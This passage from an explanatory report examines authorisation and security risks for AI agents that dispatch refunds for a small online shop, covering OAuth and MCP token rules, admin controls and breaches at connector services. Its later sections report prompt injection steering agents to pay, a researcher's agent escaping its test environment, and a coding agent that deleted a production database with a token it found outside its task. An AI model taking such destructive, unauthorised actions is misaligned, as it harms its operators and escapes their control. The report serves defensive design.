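Others can be repaired, but with some difficulty. To recover the second $42, the owner has to ask the customer to pay it back, and she may refuse. Shopify also lets a shop issue a refund as store credit, and a duplicate credit would be easier to correct as long as she hadn't spent it. Salesforce recommends planning a compensation action, a step that repairs a partial or wrong result, for each action that might need one. For a double refund, the compensation action might create a task for the owner with a draft message to the customer. A compensation action is also a dispatch, so it too can time out and run twice.

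A sent email can't be undone. The shop can send a correction, but if the message contained another customer's address, the recipient has already seen it. Li found no sign that agents take more care with irreversible actions. After an unclear failure, they repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The shop's refund workflow pays the refund and sends the email in one run, so the governance layer has to treat the whole dispatch as irreversible. If the shop moved the email into a separate workflow, the agent could wait for Shopify to confirm the refund before sending it, and retrying the refund wouldn't send a second email.

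## Whose permission a dispatch uses

Suppose the shop's agent refunds $95 on order 1071 through a connector whose token has the write_orders scope. Shopify accepts the request and issues the refund. The owner discovers that the customer never sent anything back. The developer who built the agent says the dispatch was authorised because the token permits this call.

That reply leaves out most of its premises. In full, the argument would be:

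1. The token is genuine and still valid.
2. The token's scopes cover the call.
3. The person who granted the access had the right to grant it.
4. The program using the token is the one that received the grant.
5. The grant covers this particular use: this refund, now, for the person who asked.
6. Therefore the dispatch is authorised.

Shopify checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the call. The developer has no evidence for the next three premises, and the argument depends on all three.

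### Where the argument fails

Shopify limits its own AI-tool apps to the permissions of the staff member who connects them. Other kinds of connection may lack this limit.

It is harder to establish whether the right program is using the token. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service that relies on a plain API key can't tell the intended agent from any other program that holds the same key. Some tokens work only if the sender also proves that it controls a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But the shop's agent would pass that test even when wrongly paying the $95, because it is the program that is meant to use the token.

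The problem with the refund on order 1071 is how the permission was used, which a scope doesn't describe. The survey's example is email.send, a scope that doesn't specify a recipient or a task. Tokens also usually don't expire when the work ends, so one may still be valid a week after the agent has finished the refunds it was for. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, lets a program include structured details of one transaction when it asks for permission. That would help, but software would still have to work out those details from an instruction like "process the week's refunds".

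The developer is right that the refund was authorised in one sense. Shopify can't see whether a parcel came back, and it was entitled to act on a valid request from an app the merchant had installed. But the owner is asking whether the shop permitted the refund, and the token can't show that.

### Five layers of principals

A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority counts in deciding whether an action is allowed. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals behind a tool call in five layers. At the shop they would look like this:

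| Layer | At the shop | Role |
|---|---|---|
| User | The owner or employee who asks for a refund | Delegates a task |
| Operator | The shop as a business | Sets the rules, chooses the tools and supplies credentials |
| Main agent | The program that plans the refunds | Proposes actions and hands out subtasks |
| Sub-agent | A helper that reads return forms | Does one part of the work |
| Endpoint | n8n or Shopify | Carries out the request and applies its own checks |

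An owner who gives the instruction is both user and operator, so the distinction hardly matters. It becomes important when an employee uses the agent. Even with a valid token, the employee may ask for something the shop prohibits, or the shop may have given the agent a tool that this employee isn't allowed to use.

The customer's place is less clear. The survey describes its user layer as the source of legitimate authority, and that layer also includes data subjects, the people whose data the agent handles. A customer has a say over her own data, but her return form is only a request for the shop's money and can't authorize the payment.

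Authority should narrow as it passes down the layers. A helper that reads return forms needs to read orders, but if the main agent shares its own connector, the helper can issue refunds too. Context can also be lost. The main agent may shorten the task it gives the helper, and the helper may then call Shopify with a credential that identifies the software but not the employee who made the request. The survey mentions macaroons, which are tokens that a holder can restrict further before passing them on. The main agent could add "read only, for ten minutes" to the helper's copy. This works only if the service receiving the token can interpret the added restrictions and checks them.

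The survey reviews 89 sources and runs no experiments. It describes narrowing authority at each step as a design intuition shared by a few early sources. The layers are a good way to find out whose permission is missing, but nobody has shown that a shop organised around them would pay fewer wrong refunds.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Programs were using the wrong person's authority long before AI agents existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the standard example, which took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

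Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records.

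A user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write his debugging output there. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it, and the output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the list of blocked files whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission.

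He says the failure happened because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission on its own directory, and couldn't indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between them. But some of the company's other programs needed more than two authorities, and the fix didn't extend easily to them.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and give their holder permission to use it. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for the output file. The user would have had none for the billing file, so he couldn't have made the compiler write to it, even if he knew its name.

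An agent with a connector is in much the same position as the compiler. It works for the person who asked, but it uses a credential the operator supplied. In the survey's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The main agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was only to read, and the sub-agent pays with a valid credential. The payment service can identify the program that called it, but it can't detect that the request began with a stranger's email.

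The agent's case is harder than the compiler's in one respect, because an agent receives instructions and data together as text, and a model decides what to do with them. The compiler received the file name as a separate input, so the operating system could in principle have checked it against the user's own rights.

The shop can still use part of Hardy's solution. A connector that starts only one n8n workflow is fairly close to a capability, because it both identifies the job and permits it. If an email tells the agent to export the customer list, the agent can't do so through that connector. But if the workflow pays refunds, the agent could still pay one requested in the email, so the workflow also needs to check each refund. Surapani and colleagues found no framework that enforces capabilities all the way from the user to the endpoint.

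### What MCP requires of tokens

An MCP server often sits between an agent and another company's service, so it too can become a confused deputy. Most of the protections in the current MCP specification, dated July 28, 2026, concern who may use a token and where.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the client to name the server it wants to reach when it requests a token, and requires the server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it. If the shop runs one MCP server for spreadsheets and another for refunds, a token for the spreadsheet server won't work on the refund server. This protection depends partly on the authorization server, which issues the tokens, because not every authorization server can tie a token to a recipient.

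The server also mustn't pass on the client's token. To call Shopify, an MCP server has to use a separate token that Shopify issued for that purpose. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that if the server forwards the client's token, the receiving service might treat the token as already checked by the server in between, and its logs might list the wrong program as the source of the request. A client could also avoid request limits that depend on which token it uses.

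Separate tokens have a cost, though. Shopify sees the MCP server's token and may have no idea which employee was behind the request.

The remaining rule requires a server in the middle to get the user's consent for each client. Such a server may use a single client ID, which identifies a program to the outside service, for every client that connects through it. If a user has approved this ID once, the outside service may skip its consent screen the next time. A hostile client could then get access because the user had approved a different one. To prevent this, the server must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and ask the user about any new client before sending them on to the outside service. Its consent page must name the client, list the access it requests and show where the tokens will go.

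The hostile client in this scenario gets its own identity through Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a program register itself without prior arrangement. The announcement of the July release deprecates this method (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The method will keep working for now, and servers that support it still need the separate consent.

These rules address a real form of Hardy's problem, in which one program benefits from permission a user gave to another. They wouldn't stop the payment in the invoice example, which would go out even if every token had the right recipient and every client had the user's consent.

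The July release also moves the tool's name into a header, so a gateway (a program that all requests pass through) can allow or refuse a tool without reading the rest of the message. This isn't enough for refunds, because the amount is still in the body. It helps even less with a Zapier server in agentic mode, where the agent uses the same tool for every action that changes something.

### What token exchange adds

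Token exchange is a standard way to swap one token for another, and it can give a service information that separate tokens tend to lose. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a server that receives a user's token and needs to call a second service. The server sends the token to an authorization server, which checks it and issues a new one for the second service. The new token can have fewer scopes and a shorter life, which is 60 seconds in the worked example.

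The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Suppose Ben, who answers customers' questions for the shop, asks the agent to look up an order. With impersonation, the new token identifies only Ben, so the service can't tell the agent's request from one he made himself. With delegation, the token identifies Ben as its subject and the agent as its actor, so the service can apply Ben's rights and record that the agent made the request. A token can also contain an advance specification of who may act for its subject, so the authorization server can refuse an exchange requested by some other program.

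If the main agent passes the job to a sub-agent, the token can record both, with the sub-agent as the current actor and the main agent as an earlier one. But the service must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. A service following the standard therefore couldn't refuse a request on the grounds that it had come through an agent that reads strangers' emails, even if the token showed this.

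Token exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens. If the owner revokes Ben's original token at noon and the exchanged one expires at one o'clock, the exchanged token may keep working until then unless somebody has built a way to pass on the revocation. The new token also still relies on scopes, so it can't limit the amount of a refund.

Two early drafts try to fill gaps in the standard. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors across several kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the whole chain of actors. Because both are at an early stage, the shop shouldn't expect the services it uses to support them.

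Companies can already use token exchange with MCP through the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension, which Carleton (2026) announced as stable on June 18, 2026. An employee signs in once through the company's identity provider, the system that handles logins for work accounts. The client then requests a token for a particular MCP server, which the identity provider issues only if company policy allows that employee to use the server. The client exchanges this token for an access token from the MCP server's own authorization server.

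This puts access decisions in one place, which is useful when someone joins or leaves the company. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* page says that revoking an employee's access takes effect immediately in all clients. That seems optimistic, at least for access tokens a client already holds. The identity provider can refuse to issue new tokens, but cutting off existing ones would seem to require either very short token lifetimes or a signal to each server.

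The extension also doesn't inspect what a client sends once connected; it controls only whether a user may connect the client to a server and with what scope (InfoQ, 2026). It could block Ben from the refund server, but it couldn't give him access and limit his refunds to $50.

### What an administrator can restrict

A shop can use only the controls that its products offer, whatever the standards allow. The table gives one control of each kind for the five products compared here.

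| Product | By app | By action | By user | By record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Install or uninstall its app for each AI tool | Read or write access, approved at installation | Staff permissions | A further scope for orders older than 60 days |
| Zapier | List of allowed apps for Enterprise accounts | Prohibited actions within an app | MCP access by workspace | Permissions in the connected app |
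| n8n | Credentials stored for the workflow | Choice of workflows the agent may run | Secret required by the webhook | Any check the shop adds to the workflow |
| ChatGPT | Apps on or off for a workspace | For some apps, which new actions turn on | Each member's sign-in to the service | Permissions in the connected service |
| Claude | Connectors enabled for the organisation | Scopes that the service grants | Groups in the identity provider | Permissions in the connected service |

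Only the n8n workflow can apply the shop's $100 limit, because the shop can code that rule itself. The other controls in the table govern kinds of access.

It is easy to expand an AI tool's access to a Shopify store, but a merchant can reduce that access only by uninstalling the tool's app or by reducing the permissions of the staff member who uses it. Reducing the staff member's permissions also limits what that person can do in the Shopify admin without the tool.

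In *Shopify Anthropic Connector Security Gaps*, a thread on Shopify's community forum, a merchant's chief operating officer complains that anyone in the company with Shopify access can connect Claude to the store. The officer wants to choose by role who may connect, without changing the permissions of 20 people who need them for their work. This is only one complaint, but it follows from how the control works. Staff permissions are designed to limit what a person may do, and the officer wanted to use them to limit what staff may hand to an agent.

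Claude's own controls may help with this. An administrator first enables a connector for the organisation, and until recently each user then had to authorise it separately. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a feature that instead lets users get access through their groups in the identity provider, starting with Okta. This could satisfy the merchant only if Shopify's connector supports it, which it may not, because the MCP extension behind the feature is optional.

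Because Zapier's limits on actions apply to the whole account, the shop can't stop Ben's agent from issuing refunds without also stopping a manager's nightly refund Zap. Managed mode doesn't solve this, because Zapier lets each user set up and change their own MCP servers, and Ben could add the refund action back. If the shop uses Workspaces, which divide an account among teams, it can have MCP turned off for Ben's workspace, but then his agent loses its other Zapier tools too.

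Administrators can also set a task quota for a workspace, but a call that reads a spreadsheet counts the same toward it as one that refunds $100.

### A connection that a colleague shared

Ben's Shopify account lets him read orders but not refund them. Dana, the shop's manager, can do both. Before going on holiday, Dana shares her Shopify connection in Zapier so that Ben can look up orders for customers. Ben later asks his agent to refund $80 on order 1088, and the agent finds a refund action that works with Dana's connection. May the agent dispatch the refund?

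Zapier's documentation is unclear on whether this can happen. It says that users can use app connections they own or that are shared across the account, but a few lines later it says that app connections can't be shared. The second statement comes in a passage about sharing MCP servers, so it probably means that sharing a server doesn't share the connections behind it. According to Zapier, only a server's owner can connect a client to it, so Dana could let Ben edit her server without letting his agent run anything on it. The risk comes from sharing the Shopify connection. Zapier leaves shared connections out when it sets up a new server automatically, so someone would have to select Dana's connection for Ben's server.

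Zapier also says that permissions inside the connected app still apply. For example, an employee who can't change someone's employment status in Rippling, a personnel system, can't do it through Zapier MCP either. This helps if the employee connected Rippling with their own account. With a shared connection, Rippling would presumably apply the permissions of the account used to set it up. In Ben's case, the connection can issue refunds, and Shopify may have no record that he requested one.

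There is a reasonable case for allowing the refund. Dana shared the connection on purpose, the account's settings let her, and managers often delegate work. If she had told Ben to handle refunds while she was away, few people would object to his using her connection for them.

But Dana shared it for looking up orders. The owner had decided that Ben shouldn't issue refunds, and Dana's own right to issue them doesn't obviously let her overrule that decision. The token is valid and its scopes cover the call, but neither Dana nor the owner has given Ben permission for refunds, so the $80 dispatch should be refused or held for someone who can approve it.

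By default, a dispatch should be allowed only when both the person asking and the connection have the necessary rights. This rule would stop Ben's refund, but it's too strict to apply everywhere. Tymshare's users had no right to write to the statistics file, yet the compiler had to write there whenever they ran it. Likewise, the shop might want Ben to issue small refunds through the agent without giving him general refund rights in Shopify. The owner should therefore write down any exceptions, such as "Ben may refund up to $50 through the refund workflow". That exception would allow a $40 refund, but the $80 one would still need approval.

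Token exchange would help only if the token named Ben as its subject, so that the service could apply his rights. If the subject were Dana and the current actor were Ben's agent, Ben could appear only as an earlier actor, and the service would have to ignore him when deciding whether to allow the request. The exchange therefore has to start from Ben's sign-in, which Dana's shared connection can't supply.

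The shop should stop sharing Dana's connection. Ben can look up orders through Shopify's own app for ChatGPT or Claude, which Shopify limits to his permissions. For small refunds, his agent can use the n8n workflow, which has its own Shopify credential. The host must take Ben's identity from his sign-in, since a name the model fills in could be wrong. Before each dispatch, it must check that identity against the owner's written exception. It should also store Ben's name with the refund's identifier, because Shopify's records may show only the workflow's credential.

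## Security failures at the services in between

Suppose the shop's host checks Ben's identity and the $100 limit before every dispatch, and the n8n workflow issues refunds with its own Shopify credential. A thief copies that credential from the n8n server, buys $900 of goods from the shop, waits for them to arrive, and then uses the credential to ask Shopify to refund the order. The request doesn't pass through the agent, the host or the workflow, so none of their checks run. Shopify receives a valid token with the right scope and issues the refund.

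A better agent wouldn't help, because the thief never uses the agent. The token's scopes and expiry still limit what the thief can do, and the owner can revoke the token. The owner can also discover the theft by comparing the host's log with Shopify's records. If the log shows four refunds totalling $210 and Shopify shows five totalling $1,110, somebody issued the fifth without the agent.

The danger is larger when one company stores credentials for many customers, as Zapier does, because a single break-in could expose them all. Failures at such services differ in what the attacker gets and in what it takes to end the attack:

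| Failure | Example at the shop | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a credential | A thief copies the Shopify token and uses it from another computer | Revoking the token at Shopify |
| Use in place | An intruder in the Zapier account runs the refund action without ever seeing the token | Shutting the intruder out and deleting anything they set up |
| Leak between customers | A flaw in a shared system lets another customer read the shop's data | A fix by the service, and new credentials if any leaked |
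| Malicious update | An add-on for n8n arrives with hostile code in its latest version | Removing the code and replacing every credential it could reach |

### Credentials stolen from a service

Many companies had connected Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Drift's systems held OAuth tokens for those connections. A thief used stolen tokens to export large amounts of Salesforce data from August 8 to at least August 18, 2025, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

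The thief stole the tokens without having to trick the chat agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's findings that the thief had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, which cut off this access for every customer. But the thief had already searched the exported records for other secrets, such as passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those, so each company had to find and replace its own.

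The early notices also understated the problem. On August 26, Google relayed Salesloft's statement that customers without a Salesforce connection weren't affected. Two days later, Google confirmed in an update by Larsen and colleagues that the thief had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. A shop that receives such a notice should replace every credential the service holds, even if the notice names only some of them.

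A stolen token can also expose a company that never bought the service it was stolen from. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) describes a break-in at Vercel, a cloud hosting company. A Vercel employee had connected Context.ai, an AI office suite, to a work Google account. After an intrusion at Context.ai in March 2026, a thief apparently used a stolen OAuth token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace and take over the employee's account. The thief then reached stored settings that nobody had marked as sensitive, and exposed the credentials of what Vercel called a limited subset of customers. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, so a list of its approved suppliers would probably not have shown the connection.

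On October 30, 2026, Northflank, another hosting platform where a shop could run its own n8n server, warned its customers of a breach. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that the company advised them to assume the attackers had decrypted all environment variables, settings where programs often keep their keys. Some customers reported unauthorised use of their AI API keys. Northflank's engineers reviewed the first alert within about a minute and changed a network rule 19 minutes after it arrived. At the start of November, the company still hadn't said how the attackers got in or how many customers they had affected.

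Northflank's customers had more to do than Drift's because other companies had issued their keys. Northflank told each customer to revoke the keys with those companies and check the bills for unexpected use.

WorkOS is closer to a connector company, since it sells sign-in for MCP servers and integrations for agents. In *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS disclosed unauthorised access to an internal tool that its sales and customer-facing teams use. *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (WorkOS, 2026) traces that access to a security researcher's AI agent, which had escaped its testing environment. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) links these incidents to a wider pattern of hackers collecting AI access tokens and using AI tools to automate attacks. Three disclosures close together are concerning,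 but they don't show how often such services fail.

### n8n tokens in public code

Attackers can sometimes gain access with leaked credentials. GitGuardian, a company that searches for such leaks, found 4,576 n8n tokens in public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub. The commits also contained 1,255 server addresses. Of those servers, 896 were reachable, and 321 accepted at least one leaked token.

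That is 36% of the reachable servers. GitGuardian tested only servers whose addresses appeared alongside a leaked token, so the percentage doesn't apply to n8n servers in general. The Hacker News, which published GitGuardian's longer account, puts the number of n8n servers visible on the internet at more than 100,000, so the 321 are at most about 0.3% of them. The search couldn't find tokens leaked through private code or chat messages, which would add to the total.

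GitGuardian sent the servers only read requests to see whether they accepted the tokens. It then tested attacks on its own fully patched n8n server. n8n's interface doesn't reveal the values of stored credentials, but someone with permission to create and run workflows can build one that uses them. In some configurations, the workflow can also extract the values. A thief with a privileged n8n token could therefore issue refunds from the shop's server even if the Shopify token never leaked. Many of the leaked n8n tokens appeared to belong to owners or administrators.

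Many of the tokens had no expiry date. n8n introduced a default expiry of 30 days in February 2025, but older tokens can work until someone deletes them. Some tokens came from the settings files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. These files can store commands a user has approved, including any tokens in them, and a developer may publish the files with the rest of the code. Of 372 leaked tokens for n8n's MCP servers, only seven still worked.

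n8n encrypts stored credentials with a master key. GitGuardian also found 129 internet-accessible servers whose identifiers matched weak master keys that had already appeared on GitHub. Encryption adds little protection on such a server, because anyone who gets a copy of its database may be able to decrypt the credentials.

### Flaws in n8n itself

A shop that guards its tokens still depends on n8n's code being secure. CVE-2025-68613, a flaw with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10, lets an attacker insert text that n8n runs as code. On March 11, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. The listing doesn't show how many servers the attacks reached.

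Pillar Security found two more flaws in n8n, both with the maximum score of 10. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Critical Flaws in n8n AI Workflow Automation Platform Allow Complete Takeover* reports that any logged-in user could take control of the server and steal every stored credential. n8n fixed the first flaw, and 24 hours later the researchers found the second, which bypassed the fix. Version 2.4.0, from January 2026, fixed both.

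The risk these two flaws pose to the shop depends on who can log in. If only the owner can, an attacker first needs the owner's password or token. If Ben also has an account, he or anyone who stole his password could use either flaw to take the Shopify credential.

On n8n's cloud service, one compromised user could reach other customers' data in the shared system, although Infosecurity Magazine names no customer this happened to. Companies that host MCP servers for others can have the same problem. A summary in Security Boulevard's *Grafana and GitHub Breached* describes a flaw at one such company, Smithery.ai, that put more than 3,000 MCP servers and thousands of API keys at risk. The summary comes from the researchers who found the flaw, and the servers and keys it counts as at risk were not necessarily compromised.

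GitLab's *CVE-2026-65589* (2026) describes a less dramatic flaw in n8n, which masked certain credential headers on the screen but saved them in plain text in the data for each workflow run. The flaw affected some nodes that connect to AI models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A colleague with access to that data, perhaps to investigate a failed refund, could read the credentials.

The Hacker News reports that more than 50 security advisories for n8n appeared after January 2026, though this may be because researchers were looking harder at a popular product. A greater concern for a small shop is that 58% of the servers GitGuardian scanned were running a version of n8n with at least one known flaw on March 31, 2026, although not all of those flaws would let a stranger in.

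### From a code step to Zapier's website

Zapier lets customers put a step in a Zap that runs their own Python or JavaScript. In February 2026, researchers at Token Security, a company that studies credentials used by software, started from that feature and ended up able to publish code that Zapier's own website loads. Token Security's *Zapocalypse* (2026) describes how one weakness led to the next:

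1. The computer running the customer's code still had a temporary cloud credential in its memory. Zapier's software had removed the credential from the program's settings but hadn't erased it from memory.
2. The credential belonged to a role named "allow_nothing_role". Despite its name, the role could read 1,111 repositories of Zapier's packaged software.
3. The build history of one package contained a token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The token could publish new versions of any package its account controlled, without a second login check.
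4. One of those packages supplies parts of the zapier.com interface and loads in every logged-in user's browser.

The researchers stopped before publishing a tampered package, so their description of what one could have done in a user's browser is a projection. They say a free account was enough to start the attack chain, although they also describe signing up for a paid plan.

If an attacker had published such a package and Zapier had used it in its next release, the attacker could have acted as any logged-in user. The attacker couldn't have copied the shop's Shopify token, which stays on Zapier's servers, but could have made Zapier use it, for example by creating a Zap that issues refunds. The owner wouldn't have had to replace the token afterwards, but would have had to look for any Zaps or MCP servers the attacker had left behind.

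Token Security reported the chain on February 12. By February 16, Zapier had revoked the npm token and restricted the role, and it confirmed the full repair on March 5. Help Net Security's *Zapier exploit chain shows how known anti-patterns compose into critical risk* reports that Zapier found no evidence of exploitation beyond the research and that the research touched no customer data. The npm token had existed since November 2025, though, and Token Security couldn't see Zapier's logs, so only Zapier can check whether anyone else used the token during those months.

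The researchers also found an access key for Zapier's MCP service in the source code of LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to AI models. The key belonged to a LiteLLM co-founder, and the researchers used it to send themselves one email from the co-founder's Gmail account, with no agent involved. It also gave access to tools for changing and adding actions. Keeping the Gmail credential on Zapier's servers didn't protect the account, because the key that controlled the credential was in LiteLLM's code.

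A malicious update had already reached some of Zapier's packages by then. According to Zapier, a routine update on November 24, 2025 downloaded an infected open-source library, which then pushed unauthorised changes to packages that developers use to build Zapier integrations. Zapier detected the changes at 5:50 a.m. UTC and withdrew the packages at 10:30. It says the packages were available for 4 hours and 40 minutes, but it counts only from detection, so the actual period may have been somewhat longer.

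Zapier found no loss of customer data and no integrations built with the infected packages. It hired an outside company to check and replaced any credentials the attack might have exposed. The npm token that Token Security later recovered dates from the same month. That may be a coincidence, but replacing a token doesn't help if the build process leaks the new one too.

n8n's community nodes expose the shop to the same risk, because an update can make a previously harmless add-on malicious. The owner should install a specific version and review updates before accepting them, though this also delays security fixes.

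### 253 bugs in 118 MCP servers

Intermediaries also include thousands of small MCP servers, many of them free code from GitHub. In *ToFu*, an October 2026 study, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues tested such servers by fuzzing, which means running a program with many unusual or hostile inputs. Their software uses a tool's description to work out what each input should be. If a tool is described as reading files only in one folder, for example, the software tries to make it read a file elsewhere.

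The researchers began with 13,875 catalogue entries and ended with 273 servers on which at least one tool call succeeded. Their software reported 508 possible bugs. After a manual review they removed 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers:

| Kind of bug | Number | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns hostile text without making it harmless |
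| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reaches files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | An input creates false entries in a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The server contacts an address the attacker chose |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Sensitive data leaves the server |
| Command injection | 3 | The server runs the attacker's commands |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool doesn't clean up after itself |

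Of the tested servers, 43% had at least one bug, but about two thirds of the bugs were reflected output or log injection. These are usually less serious than bugs that let an attacker run commands, although hostile text in a tool's reply can become a prompt injection when the model reads it. Path traversal is more worrying for a server that stores a token, because it might expose the file that holds the token.

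None of this shows that anyone attacked these servers. The study assumes that an attacker can influence a tool's inputs, for instance through an email or web page the model reads. That assumption is fair, because when the researchers gave models a ready-made tool call to repeat, all six agent frameworks they tried treated the repeated text as a real call. Some tools also damaged the test computer. One server deleted files outside its folder, and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened.

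The study provides much less evidence about servers like the shop's. The researchers couldn't test most servers that need a login because they had no accounts for them. On a Google Workspace server, only one tool call worked. Most calls to a Shopify refund server would probably have failed too, so the 43% figure isn't an estimate for refund servers.

A clean result from a scanner is also weak evidence that a server is safe. Ananto and colleagues ran five other methods on the same 273 servers, and each flagged between 46 and 119 of them. The methods often flagged different servers, partly because they look for different problems. The shop should prefer a server that the service itself maintains, and run any other server with a token that permits as little as possible.

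### Whether an intermediary is safer than doing it yourself

Many of the leaks above happened because people kept their own keys, so a shop that does the same is not necessarily safer. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The 321 n8n servers accepted tokens that their users had published, not tokens stolen from n8n.

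A large intermediary can also fix a problem for all its customers at once. Zapier's customers didn't have to do anything after the February report, whereas the owner of an n8n server has to notice each update and install it. Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke Drift's tokens in one day. If 700 firms had each kept a token in their own scripts, some would probably have taken months to replace it, and a few would never have found out.

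One argument against intermediaries is that they are much more attractive targets for thieves. Customers also can't inspect an intermediary's logs, so they depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Using an intermediary doesn't necessarily reduce the number of keys in circulation either, because the shop still needs a credential to reach Zapier. People leak those credentials too, as the LiteLLM key shows.

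An intermediary can lower each shop's risk of having its keys stolen while exposing all the shops to theft at once. Suppose, using made-up figures, that a small shop that keeps its own keys has a 1 in 200 chance of losing them in a year, and an intermediary has a 1 in 500 chance of losing everyone's. The intermediary is the safer choice for any one shop. Across 10,000 shops, separate storage would lead to about 50 thefts a year, and the intermediary to an average of 20. But the intermediary's thefts would all happen together, 10,000 at once about every 500 years. This clustering matters to insurers and regulators, but mostly not to an owner choosing a product. A shop that uses both Zapier and its own n8n server, as this one does, has both risks, which total about 0.7% a year if each provides the same Shopify access.

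Nobody has published real values for these figures. The count of 28.65 million includes secrets of every kind and doesn't show how many were still usable or how many keys their owners kept safe. The Drift theft might have affected 700 organisations, out of an unstated number of customers. Breaches at large companies also make the news, while a shop that loses $900 through a leaked key may never report the loss or learn its cause.

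A useful study would follow small firms with similar technical skill for several years, some holding their own keys and others using an intermediary. Matching on skill matters because firms that run their own servers may be better at security to begin with. The study would count thefts per thousand credentials, the time from each leak to revocation, and the money lost. Shopify is well placed to do this because it can see which app each token belongs to and when someone revokes it. It could compare misuse of tokens held by intermediaries with misuse of tokens held by merchants' own apps, though it would need merchants to report which refunds were fraudulent.

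Until someone does such a study, the choice depends on who will maintain the server. A shop with nobody to install n8n's updates within a few days is probably safer with a hosted service connected only to the apps the agent needs. A shop that has someone who can do this can reasonably keep n8n, and should then remove its Shopify connection from Zapier unless something else needs it.

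## How an agent comes to send the wrong dispatch

An agent can send a wrong dispatch even if nobody has stolen a token and every service in between works properly. The model may make a mistake, exceed the owner's instructions, or be steered by text it has read.

If a customer returns a $38 lamp from a large order, number 1103, the agent might make an error, swapping two digits and refunding $83. On another order, it might overreach, learning that a $150 refund is over the shop's limit and paying it as two refunds of $75. Or the lamp's return form might contain a sentence that the model takes as an instruction to refund $95. Shopify would accept the requests in all three cases.

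How much the shop could lose depends on the cause. The agent's own mistakes affect whichever orders it happens to misread, and some favour the shop. An attacker chooses the amount, probably just under $100, and can send the same text again if it works.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Most errors are small. In 2025, Olvera asked Claude to schedule a dinner with colleagues, and it got the start time wrong twice. The same kind of error does far more damage when the agent holds a powerful credential.

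PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to run their business. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the programming agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes, when it found that a credential didn't match. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), it decided without asking to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It searched the code, found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it. A single request deleted the volume, along with the live database and backups stored on it.

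The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in a catalogue of AI incidents. The entry also mentions significant data loss, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. The Verge also advises some caution about the details, because part of the story comes from the chatbot's account. A model writes such an account after the event, and it may be only a plausible explanation.

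The case involves both error and overreach. If the agent meant to change only the test system, it deleted the live database because it was wrong about what the volume contained. But nobody had given the agent that token for this task, so using it would have been overreach even if the volume had been empty. Railway accepted the request because the token was valid, and PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed deletions.

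The agent found a credential on its own, which is a worry for the shop. If the shop's agent can open n8n's settings files or the owner's old emails, it may find a Shopify token there and use it to bypass the host's checks. The owner should keep tokens out of anything the agent can read, and keep a copy of the shop's records where the agent can't use its credentials to delete it.

### Going past the instruction

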